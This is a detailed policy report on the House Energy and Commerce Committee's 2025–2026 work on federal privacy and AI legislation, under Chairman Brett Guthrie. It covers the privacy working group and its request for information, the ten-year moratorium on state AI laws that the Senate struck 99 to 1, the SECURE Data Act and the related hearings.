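# The House Energy and Commerce Committee's work on AI and privacy under Brett Guthrie in 2025

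## The committee, its leaders and the order of events in 2025

The Energy and Commerce Committee of the US House of Representatives drafts federal law on many subjects, including consumer protection, communications and the internet. During 2025 its Republican majority, under Chairman Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, argued that data privacy and artificial intelligence each needed one national standard. Each state could write its own rules on both, and supporters of a national standard call the result a patchwork. On privacy, a working group of nine Republicans gathered views for a new bill. On AI, the committee held hearings and in May approved a ten-year ban, usually called the moratorium, on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI. The House passed the ban as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it from the bill on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

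### What the committee controls

The House created the committee in 1795 to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. According to its *About E&C*, the committee has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee in Congress (one that writes policy rather than allotting money). Its subjects include Medicaid, car safety, privacy, data security and the internet. It also oversees the Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2025 it had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so Republicans could approve a measure without any Democratic votes.

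The committee divides its work among six subcommittees. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Resolution* (2025), which Guthrie offered in January, assigned consumer privacy, data security and the FTC to the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade ("the subcommittee"). It assigned "technology generally" and the privacy of communications to a separate panel on communications. None of the six descriptions mentions AI, but the subcommittee held hearings on it, the full committee held another, and the AI moratorium was in the communications part of the budget bill.

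### Who was who

Guthrie became chairman at the start of 2025, after Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington State left. She had led the committee's privacy work for years. John Joyce, a physician from Pennsylvania and the committee's vice chairman, led the privacy working group. Gus Bilirakis of Florida chaired the subcommittee.

The subcommittee has formal charge of consumer privacy, but Bilirakis was not in the working group. Axios reported that its eight members besides Joyce were Troy Balderson, Julie Fedorchak, Russell Fry, Craig Goldman, Morgan Griffith, Tom Kean, Nick Langworthy and Jay Obernolte. Four of them (Obernolte, Fry, Kean and Goldman) also sat on the subcommittee. Joyce did not, though he attended its May hearing to read out Guthrie's statement. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the all-Republican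 membership probably reflected a wish to settle the party's own position on privacy before attempting major legislation.

Obernolte, a California Republican, is the clearest link between AI and privacy. He was in the California legislature when it passed the state's consumer privacy law, and he later co-led the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which published its recommendations in December 2024. Zweifel-Keegan reports that at a conference in February 2025, Obernolte urged Congress to set a national AI standard before a patchwork of state laws formed, as one already had in privacy. Guthrie later said the moratorium language came from Obernolte and other members of the task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

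Frank Pallone of New Jersey was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, of the full committee. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois was ranking member of the subcommittee and had announced her retirement by the time of its May hearing. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, also on the subcommittee, became one of the bluntest critics of how Republican leaders had handled privacy, but she agreed with them that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers. Pallone wanted strong federal legislation on both AI and privacy. The Democrats disagreed with the majority about what a federal law should do to existing state laws, and about whether Congress should restrain the states before it had passed a law of its own.

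### Preemption and the federal floor

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can choose how far the override goes. Suppose a federal privacy law gives companies 45 days to delete a customer's data on request, while one state allows them only 30. If the federal law is a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, companies must still meet the 30-day deadline in that state. If the federal law replaces state rules, the deadline is 45 days everywhere, and customers in the stricter state may wait 15 days longer.

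Much of the argument over a comprehensive privacy law, one that covers personal data across most of the economy, is about whether it should set a floor for state laws or replace them. A floor leaves companies with different rules in different states, the problem that supporters of a national standard want to solve. Full replacement solves it, but people in states with strong laws may lose some protection. The moratorium, by contrast, would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws but would not have supplied federal AI rules to replace them.

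### Two privacy bills that failed

The committee had come close to a national privacy law twice. In July 2022, when Democrats held the House and Pallone was chairman, it approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have replaced most state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions, but it never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as California law. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized its enforcement provisions and did not take up the bill.

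Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers then wrote a second bill together, the American Privacy Rights Act, and unveiled it in 2024, after Republicans had taken control of the House. McMorris Rodgers scheduled a markup for June 27, 2024, at which the committee would have amended the bill and voted on it, but she cancelled it at the last minute, as the Free State Foundation's *House Commerce Leaders Create Privacy Working Group* (2025) recounts.

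Democrats blame the Republican leadership for that. The official transcript of the subcommittee's May 2025 hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), records Trahan telling colleagues that the Speaker and majority leader "caved" as soon as large technology companies began to lobby against the bill. Pallone made the same charge in his statement at the hearing. Axios supported part of this account, reporting that McMorris Rodgers dropped the markup for lack of leadership backing. But it attributed the underlying trouble to long-running disputes over preemption and a private right of action (the right of individuals to sue companies that break the law), along with wariness about regulating AI. Lobbying may well have sharpened those disputes, but Trahan and Pallone offered no evidence at the hearing that it decided the matter.

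Republicans blame the states for the lack of a federal privacy law. Gross (2025), in *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations*, quotes Obernolte saying at the same hearing that states "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and are "preventing us from doing this now". Gross places the remark among comments on state AI bills, but Obernolte went on to call the experience an "object lesson" in why Congress needed a moratorium, which makes most sense if he meant the failure to pass a privacy law. This explanation fits 2022 well, when a Speaker from California held back a bill that would have displaced California's law, but it fits 2024 less well, because the leaders who withheld support that year were Republicans.

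### From the working group to the Senate vote

Guthrie and Joyce announced the working group on February 12, 2025, saying they wanted a framework that could "get across the finish line". The same day, the subcommittee held its first hearing of the year, on AI in manufacturing. At the hearing, Pallone raised a separate privacy complaint, about reports that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had gained access to sensitive personal data in federal agencies' systems.

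On February 21, Guthrie and Joyce issued a request for information, a public list of questions about what a federal privacy law should contain, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Committee Seeks Comment on New Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025) gave respondents until April 7 and included a question on state AI rules. On April 9, the full committee held a hearing on AI, its energy needs and American competitiveness.

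Guthrie made the moratorium public on Sunday, May 11, when he released the committee's portion of the budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) proposed barring state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment, with several exceptions. The definition of an automated decision system extended well beyond chatbots to any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision.

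The idea was about a year old by then and came from outside the committee. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces it to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would hold off burdensome new federal and state AI rules. His model was a 1998 law that had barred certain state taxes on the internet. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, cited the same law at a Senate hearing the week before the House markup. He asked technology executives there whether they would support a ten-year learning period for state AI regulation. This history is compatible with Guthrie's account of where the language came from, since Obernolte and his colleagues could have drafted text around an existing idea. But it means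 the committee's own hearings and questionnaire were at most one source of the proposal.

Republicans attached the moratorium to a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd Rule limits reconciliation bills to matters of spending and revenue, and the National Conference of State Legislatures told the committee in a letter on May 13 that the moratorium could break that rule. The committee's text placed the moratorium directly after a $500 million appropriation for the Department of Commerce to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Hendrix reports that Obernolte connected the two during the markup, arguing that if differing state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI, the department would struggle to buy it.

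The markup opened at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, May 13, and ended at 4:17 p.m. the next day. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), the official record of its votes, shows that members approved the communications subtitle, including the moratorium, by 29 to 24. The vote on Pallone's amendment to delete the moratorium, which failed 24 to 29, is a better measure of support for it, because the subtitle also covered radio spectrum auctions and money for the Department of Commerce. Both totals are consistent with a party-line vote with one Republican missing.

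The subcommittee did not hold its hearing on AI regulation, the one closest in subject to the moratorium, until May 21, a week later. Thierer, one of the four witnesses, urged Congress to adopt the moratorium, but the committee had already acted on it. Trahan complained that Republicans had forced it through "last week", in the middle of the night. Pallone could not deliver his opening statement because he had spent the night fighting the budget bill in the Rules Committee, the last stop before the House floor. The testimony could still influence members about to vote on the House floor, or senators after them, but it came too late to inform the committee's decision. Any preparation the committee made for that decision must have come from the February and April hearings and the answers to the RFI.

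The House passed the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, less than a day after the hearing began. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) gives the result as 215 to 214, with two Republicans voting against and one member voting present. Parkinson, Peller and colleagues (2025) reported for ABC News, in *Republican-led House passes Trump agenda bill by a single vote*, that the vote took place early on Thursday, May 22. The Cloakroom's summary is dated May 21 because a legislative day can run past midnight. By the time of the vote, the moratorium in the bill was slightly narrower than the one the committee had approved. According to the IAPP, the new wording applied to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, and it exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

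In the Senate, Republicans as well as Democrats opposed the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and some objected that the Senate's version put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a weaker version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and, with Cantwell's support, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on Tuesday, July 1. The Congressional Record (2025) lists the same count under June 30, the day the sitting began. Later in that sitting, the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version, which did not limit state AI laws, on July 3, and President Trump signed it the next day, as Inside Privacy records.

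## The privacy working group: its questions, the answers and the resulting bill

Guthrie and Joyce linked privacy to AI in the first paragraph of their request for information (RFI). They wrote that American leadership in digital technologies, "including artificial intelligence," underpins the country's economic and national security. They described a "complex web" of state and federal privacy laws that sometimes conflict, and said Congress had long sought a standard that would protect consumers while keeping the United States ahead. Their argument assumes, without saying so, that differing privacy laws hold American technology companies back. The committee offered no evidence for this in the RFI, but it invited respondents to send data, reports and case studies along with answers of up to 3,500 words.

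Critics objected to the working group's all-Republican membership from the start. The Center for American Progress' *Response to the House Energy & Commerce Privacy Working Group Request* (2025) contrasted the group with the committee's earlier bipartisan efforts. The center, a left-leaning think tank, also doubted that the RFI was necessary. The committee had held 13 privacy hearings in the previous Congress alone, and experts had long since stated their positions on almost every question in the RFI.

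### The sixteen questions

The first three questions were about which companies a law should cover, what each should have to do, and whether a company's size should affect its duties. They distinguished controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle data for a controller. Four more were about definitions of personal and sensitive information, disclosures, consumer rights and extra protection for sensitive data. One was about data security, and three were about enforcement, including whether a safe harbor (legal protection for companies that follow an approved standard) would help or harm compliance. The other five, four on existing laws and one on AI, included the questions that matter most to the dispute over state law.

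In question III.B, the working group asked how far privacy protections "are fragmented at the state-level" and what costs result. The wording implies that differences among states are a cost. The group did not ask about their benefits, such as letting one state try a rule before others copy it, though it did ask about both the benefits and the costs of giving agencies sole enforcement authority. It listed "uneven rights for consumers" among the costs of fragmentation, so a respondent could answer that Congress should raise protection in the weakest states and leave the strongest alone. The group did not specify how to measure the cost to business. Laws can differ without conflicting. For example, a company can meet both a 30-day and a 45-day deadline by acting within 30 days. It still has to learn both laws, but that is a smaller burden than facing two laws it cannot both obey.

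In Question III.C, the working group cited "the proliferation of state requirements" and asked for the "appropriate degree of preemption," assuming there would be some. Opponents of replacing state laws entirely could still answer by proposing a federal floor, which would preempt only weaker state rules. The working group did not say whether the question covered only comprehensive state privacy laws or also narrower ones, such as those on biometric data.

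Question V.A, on AI, had the most neutral wording of the three. The group asked how a federal privacy law should "account for" state AI frameworks, including rules on automated decision-making. Congress could do that by copying, preserving or overriding them. Privacy Daily's *House Republicans Seek Input on Private Right of Action, AI Preemption* (2025) treated the question as one about preemption. The question's introduction supports that reading, because it describes a growing number of state AI laws and raises their effect on "U.S. AI leadership." Privacy Daily also pointed out that sole enforcement by "expert agencies" would rule out lawsuits by individuals.

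### Answers on preemption

Most of the public answers favored a federal law that would replace state privacy laws. David Botero, who analyzed 45 of them for the IAPP (2025), counted 35 for full replacement, nine for a federal floor that states could exceed and six with no position. Those counts add up to 50, so either at least one is wrong or some comments fell into two groups, but a discrepancy of five would not change the majority. The 45 comments are fewer than a fifth of the answers the committee later said it had received, and the rest may have divided differently. Respondents chose what to address. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concentrated on existing laws, AI and enforcement, while the Center for American Progress set out four protections it considered essential instead of answering every question.

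The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Request for Information to Explore Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025) made the fullest business case. The Chamber asked for "strong preemption," arguing that companies need consistent rules to use data for purposes such as diagnosing cancer or tracking wildfires. It offered Congress a model it calls the Consensus Privacy Approach. Sixteen states, including Kentucky, Texas and Virginia, had adopted versions of it, covering over 100 million people. These laws let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of some uses, and they leave enforcement to government agencies.

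According to Botero, the Chamber also argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small businesses and that a patchwork of 50 state laws would cost the economy $1 trillion. Botero reports no time period or method for that figure. A cost of $1 trillion would be about 3% of US economic output if it fell in a single year, but about 0.3% a year if it were spread over ten. Without the period, the figure is of little use in deciding how much state protection would be worth giving up.

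The California Privacy Protection Agency and New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, answered in a joint letter, *Privacy Working Group* (2025). They asked for a federal law that sets minimum protections and lets states add more. The regulators wrote that state privacy laws are "remarkably consistent" because states cooperate in writing them, and that the differences are mostly minor, such as how large a company must be before a law applies. They added that where states do differ, they often improve on one another's laws. Colorado and Virginia, for example, took California's opt-out rights and added a right to opt out of profiling, which most later states adopted. The regulators also cited federal laws on health, financial and credit data that let states add protections, and warned that preemption could take existing rights from people in about 20 states.

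The Chamber and the regulators therefore agreed that most state laws resemble one another, but drew opposite conclusions. The resemblance weakens the Chamber's cost argument, because a company that already complies with Virginia's law should have to spend little more to comply with Kentucky's. It also weakens the regulators' warning, because a federal law on the common model would remove few protections from people in most of those states. Most of the lost protections would be in states with stricter laws, above all California, but replacing those laws would also save companies the most.

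The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), a civil rights group, likewise accepted only "floor preemption." It argued that states had led in protecting communities of color, first on privacy and then on AI, while federal discrimination law still had large gaps. It said an online business could lawfully charge women higher prices or refuse to sell to Christians. On preemption, the Center for American Progress asked only that federal law leave in place state bans on especially dangerous uses of AI.

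### Answers on AI

Far fewer respondents asked Congress to override state AI laws than asked it to override state privacy laws. Botero found that nine of the 45 comments (20%) favored overriding state AI laws, and that the other 80% opposed it or did not address it. Botero concluded that most respondents wanted to keep the issue out of a privacy law, but the 80% figure cannot show that because it includes respondents who did not address the issue. The public answers gave the committee little support for the moratorium it approved five weeks after the deadline.

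The Chamber was among the nine. It predicted that a second patchwork of laws, for AI, would emerge and hurt entrepreneurs and small businesses, and argued that general privacy rights would protect people's data however a company used AI. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2025), a submission from a technology policy think tank, likewise called for a federal privacy law that would preempt state AI frameworks, including their rules on automated decisions. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed federal rules specific to AI. NetChoice argued that flexible, technology-neutral principles would adapt better as the technology changed.

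The Center for American Progress replied that regulating data is not enough, because some uses of AI are too dangerous to allow. Its examples were firing workers automatically, identifying people in real time by their faces or other biometric traits, and social scoring. It wanted Congress to restrict these uses outright and to leave states free to ban them, since states can act when Congress is "unable or unwilling" to. This argument applies with more force to a federal law that overrides state bans without creating federal ones.

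The Lawyers' Committee wanted companies to test automated systems for bias before using them, in addition to whatever states required, and it gave the more concrete evidence of harm. Amazon had used a hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing the word "women's." The group also cited a University of California, Berkeley, study that found Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates on home loans than white and Asian borrowers, at a cost of $250 million to $500 million a year. These cases support a testing requirement, but they are weaker evidence that states should be the ones to impose it, because a strong federal rule would work as well and federal law already prohibits discrimination in lending and hiring.

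### The SECURE Data Act

Joyce introduced the resulting bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on April 21, 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee announced in *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy Bills* that the working group had received over 250 written responses and met with over 170 organizations. All nine members of the group sponsored the bill. A companion bill from the Financial Services Committee covers banks and other financial institutions, which Joyce's bill exempts.

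The U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026) would apply mainly to companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year and have revenue of at least $25 million. A lower threshold of 100,000 people would apply to companies that earn a quarter or more of their revenue from selling data. Consumers could see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and companies would normally have 45 days to respond to a request. Consumers could also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain automated decisions. Companies would need consent before using sensitive data, and a parent's consent before using the data of anyone under 16.

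The right concerning automated decisions covers only those that have "a legal or similarly significant effect" and that software makes with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention." A company would have to warn the person before such a decision and offer a way to opt out. It would have to do neither if an employee looked over each decision, however briefly. The committee's Republicans used a much narrower definition for this consumer right than they had in the moratorium, which was meant to restrain states and covered any system that "materially" influenced a human decision.

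The bill's data minimization rule would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes the company chooses and discloses. A recipe app that listed advertising as a purpose could collect whatever data its advertising reasonably required, until a user opted out. The Center for American Progress had asked Congress to allow only the data needed for the service a person requests, and under that test the app could collect very little.

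The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law. They would have to give a company 45 days' notice before suing, and if it fixed the problem in that time and promised not to repeat it, there would be no violation. Individuals could not sue. Companies that followed an approved code of conduct would be presumed to comply with the law unless an enforcer showed otherwise. The bill also forbids using personal data in ways that break federal discrimination law. Because this bans only what federal law already prohibits, it leaves the gaps the Lawyers' Committee described. The FTC could not enforce that clause and would have to pass complaints to other agencies.

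The bill's preemption clause would stop states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* lists laws that the phrase could reach, including Illinois's law on biometric data, Washington State's on health data, and California's Delete Act, which lets people ask every registered data broker to erase their records with one request. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, the clause could override state wiretap laws, many grounds for private lawsuits and potentially thousands of other laws. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, saw the bill as close to what most states already have but called preemption its most consequential part.

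The clause's reach is uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum expects courts to settle the matter one state law at a time, and notes that California's law may partly survive because it covers employees' data, which the bill exempts. Years of litigation would deny businesses the certainty that the bill's supporters promise. State rules on automated decisions look vulnerable because the bill has its own rules on the subject. The clause would be harder to apply to state AI laws that have little connection to personal data, such as those on the safety of the most powerful models.

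On nearly every disputed point, the bill matches the Chamber's position. Botero quotes the Chamber recommending the same "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" test, and the bill adopts the strong preemption and exclusive government enforcement that the Chamber wanted. It also includes the chance to fix violations and the presumption of compliance, both of which the Center for American Progress had called loopholes. The critics got a public registry of data brokers, but only a study of universal opt-outs, which are browser settings that tell every website not to sell a person's data. At least 12 states require companies to honor such signals. These similarities don't prove that the Chamber's letter shaped the bill, since the committee could have copied the same model directly from the states. The bill is weaker than that model in some respects. Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and every other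 state with a comprehensive law except Alabama, Iowa and Utah require companies to assess the risks of their more dangerous uses of data, but the bill does not.

### The June 2026 hearing

The subcommittee took up the bill on June 3, 2026. In the committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing on Establishing a Federal Data Privacy Law* (2026), Guthrie and Bilirakis defended it as following a "successful model" that states across the political spectrum had enacted. Bilirakis told the hearing that 22 states now had privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). He said this confused businesses and left people in other states without protection. Guthrie presented the bill as an alternative to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), from the news agency IANS,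 quotes him as saying that the country was "competing with China to innovate."

Pallone first objected that people would lose protections under state law. He said that Maryland could no longer bar the sale of its residents' sensitive data, and that Californians could no longer delete their records from all data brokers in one step. He added that the clause would also invalidate state laws on robocalls, data breaches and children's safety online. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) had similarly written to the committee in April that the bill would set a low national ceiling on privacy protections.

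Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, criticized the bill's minimization rule, saying it would let companies go on collecting what they liked as long as they disclosed it in a policy that few people read and no consumer can change. Fitzgerald also warned that AI was "turbocharging" companies' ability to draw inferences about people, which made weak limits on collection more dangerous. In written testimony, Fitzgerald (2026) called weak rules with broad preemption worse than no federal privacy law.

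Under the bill, a Californian would probably lose more than they gained, while someone in one of the 28 states without a comprehensive privacy law would gain rights to see and delete their data. Fitzgerald's claim at the hearing that the bill was "weaker than the weakest state law" is overstated, because the Future of Privacy Forum found that the bill includes a data minimization duty that Iowa's and Utah's laws lack.

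The business witnesses answered mainly by pointing to the states. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small firms were struggling with differing requirements and that the bill's model was "proven." Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said companies should handle people's data responsibly wherever they live. Neither point answers Pallone's objection, because a law that works well in Kentucky can still leave Californians worse off, and a federal floor would also protect people in every state.

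Two Republicans had doubts about consent. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's agreement before sharing their data, whereas the bill lets companies share most kinds of data until a person opts out. Cliff Bentz of Oregon asked what consent means online, and admitted to scrolling through policies and clicking "yes" automatically. His question also applies to Cammack's proposal to some extent, since people can agree to sharing as carelessly as they overlook the option to refuse.

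### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed no formal action on the bill between its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees in April 2026 and the end of August. Two more Republicans, Neal Dunn and Laurel Lee of Florida, had signed on by then. Roll Call reported that Joyce had described the group's aim as a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans." Such a consensus could carry the bill through the committee, but the bill would ordinarily also need Democratic votes in the Senate.

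Republicans still held the committee majority in December 2026, and Guthrie was still chair, because the winners of the November elections do not take office until January 3, 2027. The party with a majority in the House will then control the committee. If the SECURE Data Act has not become law before the new Congress convenes that day, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

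## The majority's case: China, Europe and the burden on startups

The committee's Republicans built their case for a national AI standard at three hearings, on February 12, April 9 and May 21, 2025. The first two were about competing with China, in manufacturing and then in AI. At the third, which was about regulation, they argued that European rules had held back startups there and that state AI laws could do the same to American ones.

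### February: China as a rival manufacturer

The subcommittee's February hearing was about how AI could make American factories more productive. Its vice chairman, Russ Fulcher of Idaho, said China already produced more than the United States in nine of the top 11 manufacturing industries. Guthrie, whose father had worked at a foundry that closed, said AI could help American manufacturers outpace their competitors, particularly China.

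The House Energy and Commerce Committee's official transcript, *AI in Manufacturing* (2025), contains very little about state AI laws and no request for a single federal standard. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, made five recommendations, on taxes, training, federal data, public-private partnerships and foreign trade. Jeff Kinder of the design-software company Autodesk was twice asked what held small manufacturers back. Both times he named the cost of investing in new technology and did not mention regulation.

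Russell Fry of South Carolina came closest to the later argument when he asked Barbara Humpton, chief executive of Siemens USA, whether differing rules across states and countries made it harder for manufacturers to adopt AI. Humpton said her staff were "burning a lot of calories" tracking federal, state, local and foreign rules, but she did not ask Congress to override any of them. She was more concerned that policymakers would treat all AI alike. She said factories train their systems on controlled data from their own machines, while consumer AI draws on data from many sources and carries greater risks. Obernolte agreed that the two probably needed quite different regulation, but the moratorium three months later covered both.

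Oxman also introduced the comparison with Europe, telling Obernolte that places that had regulated first were now behind in the global race. The remark was brief, and he offered no figures.

### April: the race for more powerful AI

Guthrie called the April hearing after attending a talk at the Library of Congress by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He told the full committee that the talk had given him a "sense of mission" to win the AI contest with China. He considered winning it as important as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. He said the United States had the talent and the money but still needed enough energy and the right regulation.

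At the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), Schmidt said the industry believed that superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, could arrive within a decade. He warned that if China built it first, it could direct swarms of drones or launch cyberattacks that the United States could not foresee. He said the Chinese company DeepSeek had already matched some of the best models. He also estimated that data centers would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, when an average American nuclear plant supplies about one.

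This is an argument for urgency, but it does not by itself show that Congress should override state AI laws. Schmidt asked for more energy, more skilled immigrants and light regulation of cyber and biological threats. He complained that overlapping local, state and federal rules slowed the country down, but he did not single out rules on AI. The rules he wanted Washington to override were those that delay new power lines. Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron complained of having to make similar federal and state filings for a project in New York. Both described problems with construction permits, which a ban on enforcing AI laws would not solve.

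Of the four witnesses, only Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, asked in his opening statement for "one single Federal AI governance standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. He also wanted Congress to regulate AI by how people use it, and to look for gaps in existing rules. When Neal Dunn of Florida asked whether a national privacy standard would help the country compete on data, Wang said he wanted to prevent a patchwork on privacy too. The moratorium did not contain the federal AI standard he asked for.

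David Turk, a deputy energy secretary under President Biden, agreed that the United States had to win the race but thought this required more regulation. He wanted the government to test powerful models before release to make sure they could not help terrorists build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He said that companies lacked the experts to do this alone and that the tests should be mandatory.

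China regulates AI, so its policies do not show that winning requires an absence of rules. Dunn said the Chinese Communist Party was moving fast "with zero regulations," but Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee contradicted this at a May hearing. According to the committee's transcript, she described China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which produces text or images. Those rules exempted organizations that developed the technology without offering it to the public. Harshbarger thought the exemption gave developers in China a certainty that American developers might lack, which is an argument for clear rules that exempt research.

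In April, Guthrie gave another reason for national action. Investors had told him they could not plan if the rules changed every two to four years, so he wanted a framework with broad support from both parties. The moratorium did not have that support, so a later Democratic majority could have tried to repeal it.

### May: Brussels and Sacramento

By May 21 the majority had combined these themes into a single argument. In his opening statement, which Joyce read out, Guthrie said American innovators faced "regulatory headwinds at home and abroad." These were the growing number of state AI bills, which differed in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which sets rules for AI according to the risk of each use. Guthrie said he did not want a "wild-west" with no rules. He offered the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a model. President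 Trump had signed that federal law on Monday of that week to address a specific harm that existing law had missed, the publication of sexual images, including deepfakes, without consent.

Bilirakis added that longstanding consumer protection laws already applied to AI, so Congress should be careful about imposing more duties. He said much of the AI market consisted of small startups, and that heavy regulation might prevent "the next great American company" from succeeding. He also warned that Europe was trying to write the rules for the rest of the world. He compared the EU's AI Act with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has governed how organizations collect and use personal data.

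Thierer, who had proposed a pause on new AI rules a year earlier, said American companies risked being squeezed between a "Brussels effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento effect" of state and local mandates. In his account, Congress had allowed the internet to be "largely born free" in the 1990s, and by 2022 the digital economy was producing over $4 trillion of output and supporting 8.9 million jobs. He argued that state AI laws could prevent a repeat of that success. A company might face different definitions of a "developer," a "deployer" or even "artificial intelligence" in each state where it did business.

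Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce focused on Europe. He said the EU had added the AI Act without first checking where its existing laws fell short, and had classified too many uses of AI as high-risk. He also objected to a code of practice under the act, which he said would make companies reveal valuable technical knowledge to regulators and competitors, including Chinese ones. He feared the approach would spread. South Korea, Canada and Brazil were considering it, and he said proposals in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia echoed it.

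Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the large technology companies, said European law and the state laws had "nothing in common." In her view, states had mostly acted against particular abuses and required basic disclosure. "Nothing in common" goes too far, since by her own description Colorado's law concentrates on high-impact uses of AI, as the European act does. But Heather did not compare the text of any state bill with the act. When Fry asked whether the United States risked making companies seek permission to innovate, Heather said he did not know that it was at risk "yet," though he thought states were heading that way.

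The European example also supports only half of the majority's case. Republicans objected to the AI Act because it demands too much, and to state laws partly because they differ. The AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, so any harm it does cannot come from differing laws. Heather told Obernolte that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, and gave this as a reason to support the moratorium. Europe may therefore be a warning against strict rules, but it is closer to a model for the majority on who should write them.

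### Why Europe fell behind

Guthrie said the American and European economies were about the same size in 2008, and that the American economy was now about 75% larger. He acknowledged that privacy law was only part of the reason. The GDPR and the AI Act probably cannot explain the whole gap, because they took effect in 2018 and 2024.

Trahan called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. She said the United States had spent heavily on basic research since the Second World War, welcomed skilled immigrants, and had lenient bankruptcy laws that let founders fail and try again. Europe had done less of this, she said, and research suggested these differences explained more of its shortage of large technology companies than regulation did. She did not name the research, but the hearing record includes a law review article by Anu Bradford called "The False Choice Between Digital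 Regulation and Innovation."

Marc Bhargava, a managing director at the investment firm General Catalyst, agreed with much of this. He said his firm had started in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because Harvard and MIT were nearby, and that immigrants or their children had founded 46% of Fortune 500 companies. He also pointed to Europe's fragmented markets and 24 official languages, but he thought regulation was also a cause. European AI companies his firm had backed were told to have three models audited, sent in the material, and waited over a year without a real reply. This is useful evidence of how delay can hurt a young company, though the problem was partly the auditors' failure to respond, which a better-staffed regulator could have fixed.

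Bhargava's answer fits the evidence better than either side's shorter one. Regulation can slow companies down even if it isn't the main reason Europe has so few large ones. That may be enough for the majority's case, since Congress can only address the causes it controls. But Congress also controls research funding and immigration, and in April Schmidt had asked for more skilled immigrants.

### What the figures measure

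Speakers in May used four main figures to show the cost of regulation or the strength of the American lead, but none measures the effect of a state AI law.

Guthrie said that complying with just one requirement of the AI Act costs 330,000 euros, a figure he attributed to a study. Heather repeated it as an estimate. Neither named the study or the requirement, or said whether a company would pay once or every year. The cost would be a serious burden for any startup that had to pay it, but it comes from a European requirement. A state law that only required a chatbot to identify itself as a machine would presumably cost far less.

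Bilirakis said American companies had paid 83% of all GDPR fines and asked whether Europe was targeting them. Heather thought so. He said European regulators fined American companies more heavily than European ones, sometimes without identifying any harm, and that courts had reduced or annulled some of the fines. However, American companies run many of the largest online services in Europe, and the GDPR lets regulators set higher fines for companies with more revenue, so American companies would probably pay most of the money even under fair enforcement. To show bias, Bilirakis would need to compare fines for similar violations by companies of similar size, and the 83% figure also has little to do with startups.

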